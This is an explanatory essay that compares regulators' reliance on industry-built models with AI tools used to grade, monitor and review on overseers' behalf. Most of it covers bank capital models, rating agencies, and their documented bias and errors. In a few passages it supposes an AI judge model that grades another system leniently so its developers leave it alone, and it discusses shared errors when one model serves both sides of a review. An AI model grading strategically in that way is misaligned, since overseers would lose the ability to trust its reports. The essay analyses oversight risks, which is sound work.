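# How industry-supplied regulatory models differ from AI tools that oversee AI

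## What regulators borrow from industry, and what an AI tool changes

A regulatory model is a quantitative model or safety assessment whose result a regulator relies on. The regulated industry usually builds it, and regulators have worked this way for decades. For example, a bank estimates how much it could lose on its loans, and its supervisor uses the estimate to set the capital the bank must hold. A rating agency grades a bond, and the rules for insurers or banks refer to the grade. An aircraft maker works out what would happen if a part failed in flight, and the aviation authority reads that analysis before certifying the plane.

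In the last few years, overseers have also begun to rely on oversight tools, which are AI systems that grade, monitor, investigate or review on their behalf. Most of these tools run on AI from a handful of companies, and an AI company under review may also supply the tool used to review it. Past experience with borrowed models may be a good guide to this practice, or AI tools may fail in ways that a bank's loss estimate could not.

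### Why regulators rely on models they did not build

Regulators borrow from industry mainly because firms have the information. A bank knows which of its borrowers paid late last month, while its supervisor mostly sees summaries. In March 2019, Daniel Elwell, then acting head of the US Federal Aviation Administration, had to defend aviation's version of this arrangement to senators because two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX had just killed 346 people. He said that certification had always depended on technical data from industry, and that working with industry gave the agency "knowledge that we would not otherwise obtain" (Senate Commerce Committee, *The State of Airline Safety*, 2023). Ted Cruz, who chaired the hearing, said the arrangement depends on trust in "the quality and truthfulness of the data" that industry provides.

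The firms that need a model of mortgage defaults or wing loads have the information to build it, and they also employ most of the people who can build it well. Fernández, Charnay and colleagues, writing for the ratings and data company S&P Global, cite a December 2025 study of 148 financial supervisors around the world in which 56% reported limited capacity to supervise technology-driven innovation and 54% said they lacked the capability to assess AI-based tools and models.

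Cost is another reason regulators rely on industry's models. To make its own loss estimate for one large bank, a supervisor would need years of loan records, people to clean them, and statisticians to fit a risk model, which estimates losses or defaults statistically. It would have to do the same for the next bank, whose records have a different layout, and keep every model up to date. All this would duplicate work that the banks have to do anyway. So regulators generally check firms' models instead of building their own. They read the documentation, compare results across firms and require validation, which means that people other than the builders check that a model is sound and fit for its use. This is much cheaper, but the initial estimate comes from someone who usually gains more from one answer than another.

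### Language models and the four jobs they do for overseers

A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text that can read and write text and be used for many different tasks. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study of AI in finance by the US Congress's audit office, describes two broader classes that include language models. Machine learning programs improve at a task through experience, without explicit rules for it. Generative AI is machine learning that produces new text, images, audio or video, and it needs vast amounts of training data.

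In training, the system repeatedly predicts the next small piece of a text, and the training program adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, to improve the predictions. Further training gets it to follow instructions. A user then writes a prompt in ordinary language, and the system produces its answer piece by piece, usually with some element of chance in each choice. Nobody writes a rule for finding a missing clause in a contract. The prompt sets the task, so the same language model can also summarise a news story or write computer code. This appeals to supervisors because analysing text is a core part of a regulator's daily work, as Muhtar and Gorduza (2024) pointed out in *Leveraging language models for prudential supervision* on the Bank of England's staff blog.

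Overseers now give language models four jobs, three of which come from the testing of AI itself. The first is grading test answers. A few lines of code can mark a multiple-choice test, but if the AI system under test has written an essay or medical advice, the tester may use a judge model, a language model that grades another AI system's output against a marking scheme. Judge models also make mistakes, and researchers have measured how often. The second job is monitoring agents, which are language models that use tools such as a web browser to work through a task over many steps. Another language model reads those steps as they happen and raises an alarm if one looks dangerous. The third job is searching transcripts, the records of what an agent wrote and did in each run. A large test can produce more transcripts than any team could read, so investigators have a language model search them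 for problems such as cheating.

Reviewing documents is the fourth job, and the one financial supervisors have tried most. In *Supervisory screening with large language models*, Perez-Cruz, Rishabh and Uchil (2026) worked through a realistic case for the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks. The case concerned a type of bond that counts towards a bank's capital because its holders take losses when the bank gets into serious trouble. The capital rules prescribe how those losses must fall, and the bond's prospectus, which contains the terms that bind investors, should agree with them.

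The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro the rules, a prospectus and a fixed prompt. The model paired matching passages, quoted them and sorted each difference into one of five types, such as an omission or a contradiction. Because identical inputs can produce different outputs, the researchers ran every comparison five times. They found 193 distinct differences across ten large European banks, of which 45 appeared in all five runs and 56 in only one. They kept the 79 that appeared in at least four runs as a list for human experts, who would decide whether any mattered.

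The researchers also tested the procedure on a known case. The prospectus for Credit Suisse's bonds included a condition on public support that the Swiss rule lacked, and the wording became part of a legal fight after the Swiss regulator wiped out about 16.5 billion francs of the bonds in 2023. The procedure flagged the condition in all five runs after the researchers removed names and dates from the texts. It no longer did so when they edited the texts to agree, which suggests that the finding came from the texts rather than from news coverage in the language model's training data.

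This is a good demonstration, but recurrence measures stability, and a language model can repeat the same mistake five times. The test on the ten banks lacked ground truth, the correct answer known independently of the tool. Perez-Cruz and colleagues acknowledge this and write that supervisors would need to know, before routine use, how often the tool leaves a difference that matters off the list.

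### How many supervisors use these tools

*Starting with the basics* (Prenio, 2025), a survey for the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, provides the best early count. Forty-two financial authorities responded between January and March 2025. Of these, 32 were experimenting with, developing or using generative AI for supervision, but only 12 were already using it. They used it mostly for basic tasks like drafting inspection reports, summarising filings and translating, often with public products such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot. More ambitious projects were still in development, including one authority's tool to read the minutes of board meetings and estimate how far each director dominated the discussion. Only one authority had a tool that staff needed to complete a supervisory process; elsewhere, staff mostly used the tools at their own discretion.

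Even these numbers probably make the field look more advanced than it is, since the respondents belonged to a network for sharing experience with supervisory technology. In the United States, officials at all seven federal financial regulators told GAO that they were not using generative AI for supervision or market oversight, but they used older kinds of machine learning. The securities regulator, for instance, had software that flagged possible insider trading for experts to review.

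By 2026 use had spread, though most regulators in one survey were still exploring or piloting AI. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, surveyed 130 central banks and other financial regulators. PYMNTS, a trade news site, dates the survey to between October 2025 and January 2026. About 8% reported very limited use of AI or none, 40% were exploring it, 33% were running pilots, 18% were scaling it up, and 2% described it as transforming their work. Spotting misconduct in markets was the most common supervisory use, with 31% of the regulators to whom it applied piloting or fully using AI for it.

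Those figures cover all kinds of AI. For generative AI alone, Fernández and colleagues report that 16% of the 148 supervisors in the December 2025 study were running pilots, 16% had deployed it to a limited extent and 2% were using it on a sustained basis. Authorities in emerging markets started from a lower base, but the share with AI tools in pilots or limited use rose from 17% in 2024 to 30%, according to Starling Insights' *Closing the Gap in AI-Powered SupTech* (2026).

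Central Banking's *Supervisors report sharp increase in AI adoption* shows the steepest rise, with the share of supervisors using AI at all going from 24.2% in the 2025 survey to about three quarters in 2026. Only 35 institutions answered, and the measure counts even minimal use, so the rise doesn't show that dependence tripled. The safest reading of all these surveys is that most supervisors have now tried AI but few depend on it, though that may change. Davis (2026), in *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision*, reported on 4 December 2026 that agencies were using AI to monitor firms' exposures and communications.

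### A firm's AI and an overseer's AI

Two situations are easy to confuse, partly because the same surveys cover both. In one, a regulated firm uses AI. For example, a lender has a machine learning system decide who gets a loan, and an examiner inspects that system much as she would inspect the lender's accounts. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) described a case of this in September. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and their umbrella group had published questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners who look into a bank's AI. Examiners could follow the whole playbook without using AI themselves.

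In the other situation, the overseer uses AI to judge someone else. The examiner uses a language model to identify which of the lender's policies break the rules. She may catch an error made by the lender's system, but an error made by her own tool goes straight into the official finding, and often no second examiner checks her work.

The situations differ in whose conclusion depends on the output. The comparison with regulatory models applies when a public body bases its judgement on a tool that somebody else made. The Standard's *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns* reported that only 24% of authorities collect data on the industry's adoption of AI, but this figure is about the supervision of firms' AI and has no bearing on whether the authorities' own tools work.

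### Five claims about the difference

The case for treating AI oversight tools as something new rests on the claims that older regulatory models were fixed, inspectable, built by accountable people, separate from what they assessed, and passive, and that a tool running on a language model has none of these five properties. All of these claims are hypotheses, and those about the older models are easy to accept without checking.

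The claim that regulatory models were *fixed* means that they had reproducibility: anyone could run the same input again and get the same result. A language model's results can differ by chance, as in the five runs on the bank prospectuses, or through version drift, a change in a tool's results because the model, its settings or its instructions changed. An overseer who uses an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, store and run, can at least stay on the same version. An overseer who reaches the model through a company's servers depends on the company to keep that version available.

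An *inspectable* model is like an itemised restaurant bill, on which a diner can find a dessert nobody ordered and have it struck off. If the bill showed only a total, she could suspect a mistake but not find it. Officials use the word explainability for roughly this, the ability to understand how and why a system produced its output. US banking regulators told GAO that a lack of explainability can hinder independent review and audit. Some authorities try to get round the problem by having the tool cite its sources, and Prenio describes one chatbot in development whose citations are supposed to eliminate the "black-box" problem. That seems too generous, because although a citation usefully lets the supervisor check whether the answer is right, it does not show how the system arrived at it or what it passed over.

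*Built by accountable people* means that it is clear who is responsible if something goes wrong, as when a structural engineer signs the drawings for removing a wall in a house. Responsibility for an AI oversight tool may be divided among the company that trained the language model for general use, the contractor that built the tool around it, the official who wrote the prompt and the examiner who accepted the result. This is probably common already, since the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that 65% of regulators run internal workflows on AI models from outside suppliers.

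The claim that the old models were *separate from the thing they assessed* concerns shared mistakes. If two assessors rely on the same faulty source, they can agree and both be wrong, so their agreement is worthless as a check. This is called correlated error, the tendency of two assessors to be wrong on the same items more often than chance predicts. Its worst form is false agreement, where both accept the same false claim and nothing gets flagged. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey, 76% of financial firms and 48% of regulators used OpenAI's models. This shows how easily the same language model could be used on both sides of an examination and make the same error on each, though it doesn't show that either has happened.

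The last term, *passive*, means that a model may be inaccurate, biased or misread, but does not behave strategically. Strategic behaviour means acting to influence the outcome of an assessment. The people who built regulatory models sometimes wanted a particular answer, but the claim is that the models themselves were passive, and that this is no longer certain with a language model. A judge model would be strategic if it marked another AI system leniently so that the system's developers would leave it alone. A judge model that prefers long answers is only biased, but the overseer might see the same generous grade in both cases.

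## Banks' own risk models and their capital requirements

Bank capital is a good test of the first two claims, that regulatory models were fixed and that officials could inspect them. Many supervisors have relied on banks' own risk models for loans since 2007, and researchers have compared the models' estimates with what borrowers later did.

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that comes from shareholders rather than depositors or other lenders. Shareholders take the first losses when borrowers stop paying, so supervisors require a minimum level of capital. Banks generally want that minimum to be low because they can then lend more with the same shareholders' money.

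The first international capital rules, from 1988, sorted loans into a few broad groups. For an ordinary company loan, a bank needed 8 euros of capital for every 100 it lent, however risky the borrower was. A bank could therefore pick a riskier borrower, charge more interest and hold no extra capital. The Basel Committee, the group of central banks and supervisors that writes these rules, tried to fix this in a second version, which took effect in 2007. The new rules let banks estimate the risk of each loan themselves.

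### From a default estimate to a capital requirement

Under the rules, this method is called the internal ratings-based approach. With its supervisor's approval, a bank may use its own estimates of up to four quantities, which the Basel Committee calls risk components. The probability of default is the chance that the borrower defaults within the next year. The loss given default is the share of the loan that the bank loses if the borrower defaults, after selling any collateral, such as a house. The exposure at default is the amount the borrower owes at the time of default, and the maturity is the time left on the loan.

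The bank's discretion ends with these estimates, because every bank must put them through the same published formulas, which the Basel Committee's *IRB approach* sets out for each type of loan. For a mortgage, where maturity plays no part, the capital needed per euro lent is

K = LGD × [ N( (G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R) ) − PD ]

PD is the probability of default, and LGD is the loss given default. N(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x, and G is the inverse of N. R is a correlation, which the rules set at 0.15 for mortgages.

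The formula assumes that borrowers get into trouble partly through their own bad luck and partly because the whole economy is doing badly. R determines how much the economy matters. The N term gives the share of borrowers who would default in a year so bad that only one year in a thousand is worse. Subtracting PD removes the defaults the bank expects in an average year, which other rules cover, and multiplying by LGD turns the remaining defaults into losses.

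Here is the calculation for a mortgage of €200,000 with a loss given default of 20%, first with a default probability of 1% and then with 0.5%:

| | PD of 1% | PD of 0.5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of such borrowers defaulting in the very bad year | 11.0% | 6.7% |
| Same share after subtracting expected defaults | 10.0% | 6.2% |
| Capital as a share of the loan | 2.0% | 1.25% |
| Capital in euros | about 4,000 | about 2,500 |

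If the true probability of default is 1% and the bank reports 0.5%, its capital requirement falls by about 38%. This agrees with the Basel Committee's *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights* (2019), after scaling its figures from a 25% loss given default to 20%. Reporting half the true loss given default halves the requirement.

An error of this size could go unnoticed for years, until a recession or a long run of data revealed it. Under the formula's own assumptions, a large pool of mortgages with a true default probability of 1% would have a default rate below 0.6% in half of all years, because a few very bad years raise the average. The bank's estimate of 0.5%, half the true figure, would therefore look about right in a typical year.

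### Two banks, one borrower

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied how this worked in Germany. A bank that wanted approval had to show that it had used a risk model internally for at least three years and that the model measured risk well. Supervisors examined one loan portfolio at a time, and once they approved it, all its loans moved permanently to the new approach. The bank then had to validate the model every year and adjust it if its estimates didn't match actual defaults.

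Getting approval took a lot of work for both banks and regulators. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in the sample applied, though they made about half of the loans. Many banks with approval had more than 100 risk models containing thousands of parameters. A typical risk model for company loans predicted default from figures in the borrower's accounts, such as debt, profit and sales growth. It could also use softer information, such as the quality of the management, and a loan officer could overrule the result if it seemed unreasonable.

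Regulators approved banks' models one portfolio at a time, so two banks could lend to the same company in the same year under different rules. Each had to estimate the company's chance of defaulting within a year, which should be the same for both banks. But the estimate affected capital requirements at only one of them, because the other's portfolio was still waiting for approval.

Behn and colleagues found that the risk estimates used to set capital requirements were 22% to 29% lower than those that were not. For the median loan, correcting this gap would raise the required capital from 5.19% of the unsecured amount to between 5.85% and 6.09%.

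The lower estimates were also less accurate. Between 2008 and 2012, the average estimated default probability in approved portfolios was 1.8%, while the actual default rate ranged from 2.1% to 3.0%. The same banks' estimates for portfolios still awaiting approval averaged 2.6%, and 1.9% to 2.6% of those borrowers defaulted, so the recession can't fully explain the gap. The gap was proportionally largest in the quarter of approved loans that banks rated safest, where they reported an average default probability of 0.06% and 0.53% of borrowers defaulted.

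If the formula had used actual default rates, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for the unsecured part of these loans, an increase of 76%. This is a rough calculation from only five years of data, so the direction of the error is more certain than its size.

The approved risk models ranked borrowers from safe to risky better than the other models did, but their overall estimates of risk were too low. A validator who checked only the ranking would have missed this.

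Behn and colleagues think the banks knew these borrowers were not safer, mainly because the banks charged higher interest on the approved loans, 8.8% on average against 7.9%. A bank that believed the borrowers were safer would have had little reason to charge them more. However, the researchers had to infer the interest rates from repayment records and company accounts, and could do so for only a small part of the sample.

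The researchers could not rule out that a more innocent explanation also contributed. If several banks assess a company and the most optimistic one wins its business, the central bank's records will contain that bank's low estimate of the risk. The average estimate will then be too low even if every bank was honest.

The understatement came mostly from new loans. Estimates for existing loans did not change significantly when the loans moved to the new approach, and a supervisor could easily have spotted a sudden drop. Banks could not alter an approved risk model without permission, but they could perhaps make its inputs less accurate by leaving out bad news that was hard to verify, such as doubts about a company's managers.

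Behn and colleagues doubt that having supervisors build the risk models would have solved the problem. Supervisors already had the final say on approval, and banks would have had the same reason to adapt to an official model as to their own.

### Banks that needed the relief most

If banks were deliberately understating risk, those short of capital should have done it most. Behn and colleagues found this pattern in Germany, and Plosser and Santos looked for it in the United States in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (2014). They compared different banks' estimates for the same borrower in the same quarter, using syndicated loans, which are large loans that several banks share. Their data covered 15 banks and 14,870 loans between 2010 and 2013.

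One bank's default estimates were on average 25% below the median of the banks reporting on the same loan, and another's were 69% above it. Banks with less capital tended to report lower risk. A fall of one percentage point in a bank's main capital ratio was associated with a default estimate 0.07 percentage points lower, about a tenth of the median estimate of 0.7%.

This comparison doesn't show which estimates were right, since a bank well below the median may have judged the borrower better. But there is no obvious reason for honest disagreements to vary with a bank's need for capital. The pattern remained when Plosser and Santos allowed for lasting differences between banks, such as a greater willingness to take risks. It was weaker for publicly traded borrowers, about whom outsiders know more. The low-capital banks' estimates also explained loan interest rates less well, which suggests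 that they contained less information. The published version, *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018), reached the same conclusion.

The German and American studies disagree about which loans' risk banks understate most. Required capital rises steeply with default probability when that probability is low, and more slowly when it is high. Behn and colleagues reasoned that banks therefore gain most by lowering their estimates for safe borrowers, and found the largest proportional gaps there. Plosser and Santos reasoned from the same curve that a bank must lower a risky borrower's estimate by more to save the same capital, and found that low-capital banks did so most for risky loans. Part of the conflict may come from one study measuring gaps in proportions and the other in percentage points. If both patterns can be predicted from the same curve, neither is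 strong evidence of motive. Both studies also found that understatement was linked to a bank's own shortage of capital, which is better evidence.

### Trading losses as a faster check

Banks can check their estimates of trading risk the next day, while estimates for loans take years to check. They measure trading risk with value at risk, usually a loss that they expect to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. Supervisors multiply a version of this number by at least three to set the capital for trading, so a low number saves banks money here too.

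Supervisors also count exceptions, the days on which a bank's loss exceeded its value-at-risk figure. Up to four exceptions in a year leave the bank in the green zone. Five to nine put it in the yellow zone, with closer scrutiny and a higher capital multiplier, and ten or more put it in the red zone, where the multiplier reaches four.

*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) uses 497 quarterly observations from large American, European and Canadian banks between 2002 and 2013. The banks averaged 0.54 exceptions per quarter, close to the 0.63 or so that a sound risk model should produce. But the average rose from 0.09 per quarter before the financial crisis to 1.52 between 2007 and 2009.

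More importantly, when a bank's equity capital fell by one standard deviation, the bank had 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter, over twice the usual number. A well-run risk model should produce an exception one day in a hundred, regardless of how much capital the bank has.

A crisis could reduce a bank's capital and make its risk model less accurate at the same time, without anyone cheating. To test this explanation, Begley and colleagues compared banks on either side of the line between the green and yellow zones. A bank just over the line has already incurred much of the penalty, so another exception adds less to it. These banks had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as those just below the line. A risk model seems unlikely to get much worse suddenly between the fourth exception and the fifth. Exceptions may also cluster in turbulent markets, but the main result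 held when the researchers controlled for a bank's earlier exceptions.

So even a test against each day's actual results did not stop the under-reporting. The penalty came later, when the bank might have more capital or be able to raise it more easily. Under-reporting was strongest when the whole financial system was under stress, which is when supervisors most need reliable numbers.

### What the European inspectors found

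All three studies were done from outside the banks, using reported numbers and later results. The European Central Bank, which supervises the euro area's largest banks, also sent people into the banks. It launched its Targeted Review of Internal Models in early 2016 to check that the risk models followed the rules and gave reliable, comparable results (Regulation Tomorrow, 2021).

Between 2017 and 2019, supervisors carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks, according to the ECB (2021). They recorded more than 5,000 findings of non-compliance and estimated that about a third had a material impact. Banks could keep using their risk models, in some cases with conditions.

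When the ECB finished its investigation in April 2021, it announced that the repairs had added about €275 billion to the banks' risk-weighted assets, the total of their loans and other assets after adjusting for risk. This was a 12% increase for the models it investigated, and corresponds to about €22 billion of capital at the basic requirement of 8%. Reuters' *ECB finds top euro zone banks underreport risk* (2021) reported, as one example of the errors, that banks had underestimated their losses when a borrower went bust.

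The 12% and the German study's 76% measure different things. Behn and colleagues put actual defaults into the formula for unsecured company lending, while the ECB measured the effect of its corrections across many kinds of risk. The ECB's review confirms that the errors, taken together, had favoured the banks, and that supervisors could find and correct them once they looked properly. It doesn't show that banks understated risk on purpose, because an inspector can find bad data or a poor method without learning why it was there.

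### JPMorgan changes its measure

In the German study, the risk models probably stayed the same while their inputs changed. In 2012, JPMorgan Chase changed the risk model itself. Its traders had made very large bets on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The bets earned one trader the nickname "London Whale" and lost the bank at least $6.2 billion.

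As losses grew, JPMorgan's traders were breaking the bank's own risk limits. The bank then changed how it measured the risk, with approval from as high up as its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, as Mother Jones' *I Can’t Keep This Going* reported from a 2013 Senate hearing. Managers also pressed traders to understate losses by about $660 million over several months.

The bank's own task force gave a more innocent explanation. It blamed operational errors in the new value-at-risk model, according to GlobalCapital's *VaR Model Errors Masked Derivatives Losses, Says JPMorgan*. Both accounts could be true, because people who are over their limits are probably less likely to double-check a new calculation that puts them back within them.

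The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, JPMorgan's federal regulator, could have caught this. The bank had sent it reports showing hundreds of limit breaches, but the regulator's officials told the hearing that they had focused on parts of the bank they thought were riskier. One of them agreed that the new way of measuring risk should have been a red flag. The Senate investigators' report criticised the regulator for failing to discover and properly investigate the trades, the Los Angeles Times (2013) reported. All this happened a year after American regulators issued guidance on managing the risks of such models.

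Such a change is similar to version drift in an AI tool, because the number changes although the thing it measures has not. But JPMorgan had to decide to make the change and get it approved, which left records that the Senate could later examine.

### The output floor

After the financial crisis, the Basel Committee added an output floor, which limits how much a flawed risk model can lower a bank's capital requirement even if nobody finds the flaw. The bank's total risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5% of what they would be under the standardised approach. That approach uses weights set by regulators and, for some borrowers, outside credit ratings, which had also proved unreliable for mortgage securities.

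Suppose a bank has risk-weighted assets of €100 billion under the standardised approach and €60 billion under its own risk models. The floor raises the second figure to €72.5 billion, so at a requirement of 8% the bank needs €5.8 billion of capital instead of €4.8 billion. Lowering its risk estimates further would not reduce that amount. But a bank whose own figure is €90 billion can still reduce its required capital by understating risk, so the floor limits how much banks can save this way but doesn't remove the incentive.

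By October 2025, the Basel Committee's members had almost finished adopting the floor and the related rules, according to an article for Eurofi (2026), a European forum on financial regulation. Since then, the agreement has become less secure. Britain published its final rules in January 2026. They take effect on 1 January 2027, with the floor phased in until 2030, according to KPMG's timeline.

The United States proposed a different approach in March 2026. Its plan has no general 72.5% floor, but it would remove most internal models for credit and operational risk, as CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, pointed out. Regulators would mostly stop relying on banks' own estimates for loans, so a floor would have much less to limit. In May, Bautzer and Wilkes (2026) noted in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* that the plan had no deadline.

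The EU is debating whether to weaken the output floor. In October, Wilkes (2026) reported in *French regulator wants permanent changes to EU’s output floor* that France's bank supervisor wants permanent changes, which its Finnish and Dutch counterparts resist. According to Walker (2026) in *Rewriting the output floor*, making the current temporary relief permanent would cut capital requirements by 2033 more than any other option under discussion.

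*Senior French bank regulator calls for output floor reforms* (Alexander, 2026) reported that on 1 December a deputy head of the French authority argued that the Targeted Review and the repairs to credit risk models had already dealt with the unexplained differences between banks. If inspection has worked, the output floor may be an unnecessary cost. The floor also gives the banks it binds less reason to prefer safe loans, which was the flaw in the 1988 rules.

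But the French argument seems overstated. The inspections ended in 2019, the banks still gain from low estimates, and the German study found that understatement grew after supervisors approved the risk models. CEPS adds that the full reform raises capital requirements only slightly across the sector, and that there is no evidence such requirements have held back lending in the euro area.

### How fixed and how open they were

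The calculation in these regulatory models was mostly fixed. The capital formula is public, and anyone with a calculator can reproduce the mortgage example. Approved risk models were also reasonably stable, since a German bank needed permission to change one. The estimates were less stable, because loan officers still supplied some of the information and new loans could carry more optimistic assumptions than old ones.

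Supervisors could inspect banks' models too, but inspection was slow and expensive. The ECB's 200 investigations averaged about three per bank, when a large bank could have more than 100 risk models. The results arrived fourteen years after the 2007 rules took effect. Behn and colleagues think supervisors missed the German bias partly because they examined risk models one at a time, which left them with too little data to separate bias from bad luck. Supervisors also didn't see the interest rates that banks charged.

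Researchers measured the bias by comparing what different banks reported about the same borrower, or by comparing a bank's estimates with its later losses. They did not need to inspect the risk models themselves. The second comparison was possible because a loan is eventually repaid or defaults. An overseer using a language model can make the first comparison by running several tools on the same documents. The second is harder, because the overseer may never find out that a tool missed a clause in a bond prospectus.

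## Credit rating agencies' models for mortgage securities

Comparing several banks' estimates for the same borrower can expose bias, but only if the banks make their estimates separately. Before the 2008 financial crisis, investors could often compare two or three credit ratings for the same mortgage security. The ratings nearly always agreed, but many were badly wrong. Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, studied a sample that included 373 securities built mostly from mortgage debt. By July 2009, 79% of the top ratings in that group had fallen.

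A credit rating is a letter grade for how likely a borrower is to repay. Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch use a scale from AAA down to D, and Moody's has a similar one. Each step on the scale, such as from AA to AA−, is called a notch. Bonds rated BBB− or better count as investment grade.

### How ratings got into the rules

John Moody began selling bond ratings to investors in 1909, but nobody had to use them until 1936. *An Assessment of the Credit Rating Agencies* (White, 2013) explains that federal regulators that year told commercial banks to buy only investment-grade bonds, as determined by "recognized rating manuals." State insurance regulators later adopted ratings too, and federal regulators of company pension plans did so after 1974.

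In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, wanted securities firms to hold more capital against riskier bonds, as judged by credit ratings. It had to specify whose ratings counted, so it created an official category of rating agency and put Moody's, S&P and Fitch in it. Over the next 25 years it admitted only four more agencies, and mergers had reduced the total to the original three by the end of 2000. The arrangement saved regulators a lot of work and gave the agencies customers who needed their ratings whether or not the ratings were any good.

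Around 1970 the agencies also stopped charging investors and began charging the companies that issued the bonds. White suspects photocopiers were part of the reason, since investors could copy a rating manual instead of buying one. The conflict of interest was obvious even then, because an issuer could threaten to take its business to another agency. When a reporter asked S&P about it in 1968, a vice president replied that there was no conflict. For the next thirty years he seemed to be right, and the agencies had a reputation for being tough. But by 2006 Moody's earned 44% of its revenue from rating complex pooled securities, more than from ordinary company bonds.

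### From a pool of loans to a AAA rating

A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) is a pool of loans or bonds that repays its investors in a fixed order. Investors buy slices of the pool, called tranches. The junior tranche takes the first losses, and the senior tranche loses money only after losses have used up the tranches below it. The senior tranche can therefore be much safer than the loans in the pool, if the loans don't all default together.

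Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2008), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, illustrate this with two bonds, each of which pays either $1 or, with a probability of 10%, nothing. The junior tranche pays $1 only if both bonds pay. The senior tranche pays $1 unless both default, and the chance of that is

P(both default) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

Here p is each bond's chance of default, and ρ is the default correlation, which is 0 if the bonds default independently and 1 if they always default together. The formula gives these results:

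| Default correlation | Senior tranche fails | Junior tranche fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.0% | 19.0% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 17.2% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 14.5% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% |

The senior tranche is ten times as likely to fail in the last row as in the first, although the bonds themselves are no riskier. The two tranches' chances of failure add up to 20% in every row, so correlation only moves risk from one group of investors to the other. A wrong assumption about correlation is hard to notice because each bond still defaults 10% of the time. An agency could estimate that rate correctly and still be badly wrong about the senior tranche.

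For a real CDO, the agency's software simulated thousands of outcomes for the pool. It then found the loss that the pool would exceed only as often as the agency's AAA standard allowed. Fitch's standard for a seven-year CDO was a 0.08% chance. If that loss was 30% of the pool, the remaining 70% could in principle be rated AAA. The investment bank arranging the deal also had to show, in a separate analysis of the payments, that the AAA tranche could survive a loss of more than 30% of the pool.

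Coval and colleagues simulated pools of 100 bonds rated just below investment grade, with a default correlation of 0.2. The senior tranche, which made up 88% of the funding, earned a AAA rating. When they raised the bonds' default probability from 5% to 10%, the tranche's rating fell to A+, but its expected payment hardly changed.

They then pooled the middle tranches of 40 such CDOs and cut the new pool into tranches again. The middle tranche of this second-round CDO was also rated AAA at first. Raising the default probability from 5% to 7.5% cut its rating to BBB−, and at 10% it lost half its expected payment. Many mortgage securities were already tranches of a pool, so a CDO that bought them was itself a second-round CDO. Large-scale lending to subprime borrowers, who had poor credit records, was also recent, so the agencies had little history on which to base their estimates. In March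 2007 an investment firm learned on a conference call that Fitch's model assumed house prices would keep rising.

### Ratings that departed from the models

Griffin and Tang found that flaws in the agencies' models were only part of the reason for the failure. They had one agency's model results for 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. Their own simple simulation reproduced those results well, with a correlation of 0.82. The correlation between the model results and the AAA share the agency actually approved was only 0.49.

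In 84% of cases the agency approved a larger AAA tranche than its model supported. The average addition was about 12% of the whole CDO. The additions were largest for the weakest fifth of deals, where the model supported a AAA share of 42.6% and the agency approved 69.4%, and almost zero for the strongest fifth.

The agencies have always said that a committee decides the rating and may consider things the model leaves out. Considering such things is reasonable in principle, since an experienced manager or an insurance policy can make a CDO safer. But Griffin and Tang found that neither explained the committees' adjustments to the model's results, and that CDOs with larger adjustments later had more downgrades. The published version, *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012), adds that the adjustments made AAA tranches increasingly large over time.

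The agency had also loosened the standard it used in the model. Before April 2007, about nine in ten AAA tranches met only its requirement for AA. Griffin and Tang estimate that if the agency had followed its own model and standards, it would have rated the average AAA tranche BBB.

*Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (Griffin and Tang, 2011) compared two departments of one agency. The department that rated new deals made more favourable assumptions than the one that monitored existing deals. CDOs with the more favourable assumptions were more likely to be downgraded later, so useful warnings probably existed inside the agency.

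The SEC examined the agencies in 2008 and reached similar conclusions from their internal documents. In one email, a manager hoped that everyone would be "wealthy and retired by the time this house of cards falters". Lori Richards, who ran the SEC's examinations office, said her office had found shortcomings in the rating process at every firm. Risk.net's *SEC hits out at agencies over RMBS* reports that agency staff often made "out of model" adjustments, so investors did not know the full criteria. Two agencies had issued some ratings before resolving problems that came up in the analysis.

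S&P's president told Congress that the SEC had found no evidence that the firm had compromised its standards to please issuers. Griffin and Tang thought this seemed correct based on the emails, since the examiners had reviewed more than two million and found only a few embarrassing ones. The statistical evidence is stronger than the emails because it covers hundreds of deals and doesn't depend on anyone having written down a motive.

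### The coding error at Moody's

In 2006 Moody's built a model for a new product called the constant proportion debt obligation. Its issuers used leverage to sell insurance against corporate defaults and promised investors a high fixed return over ten years. Moody's gave the first one its top rating that September and had rated notes from eleven more issuers by the end of the year.

In January 2007 an investment bank's model gave a different result from Moody's model, and Moody's asked an analyst in New York to find out why. The analyst found a coding error that had raised the results of Moody's model by 1.5 to 3.5 notches for eleven of the twelve issuers (SEC, 2010). The affected notes were worth just under $1 billion.

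Moody's corrected the code in February but left the ratings unchanged. In April the rating committee voted against downgrades, partly because it worried about the firm's reputation. Moody's began downgrading the notes in January 2008 and gave market conditions as the reason. The *Financial Times* made the error public four months later, and Moody's then dismissed three managers. The SEC decided not to bring a fraud case because it was unsure it had jurisdiction over the committee's conduct in Europe, where the committee had met.

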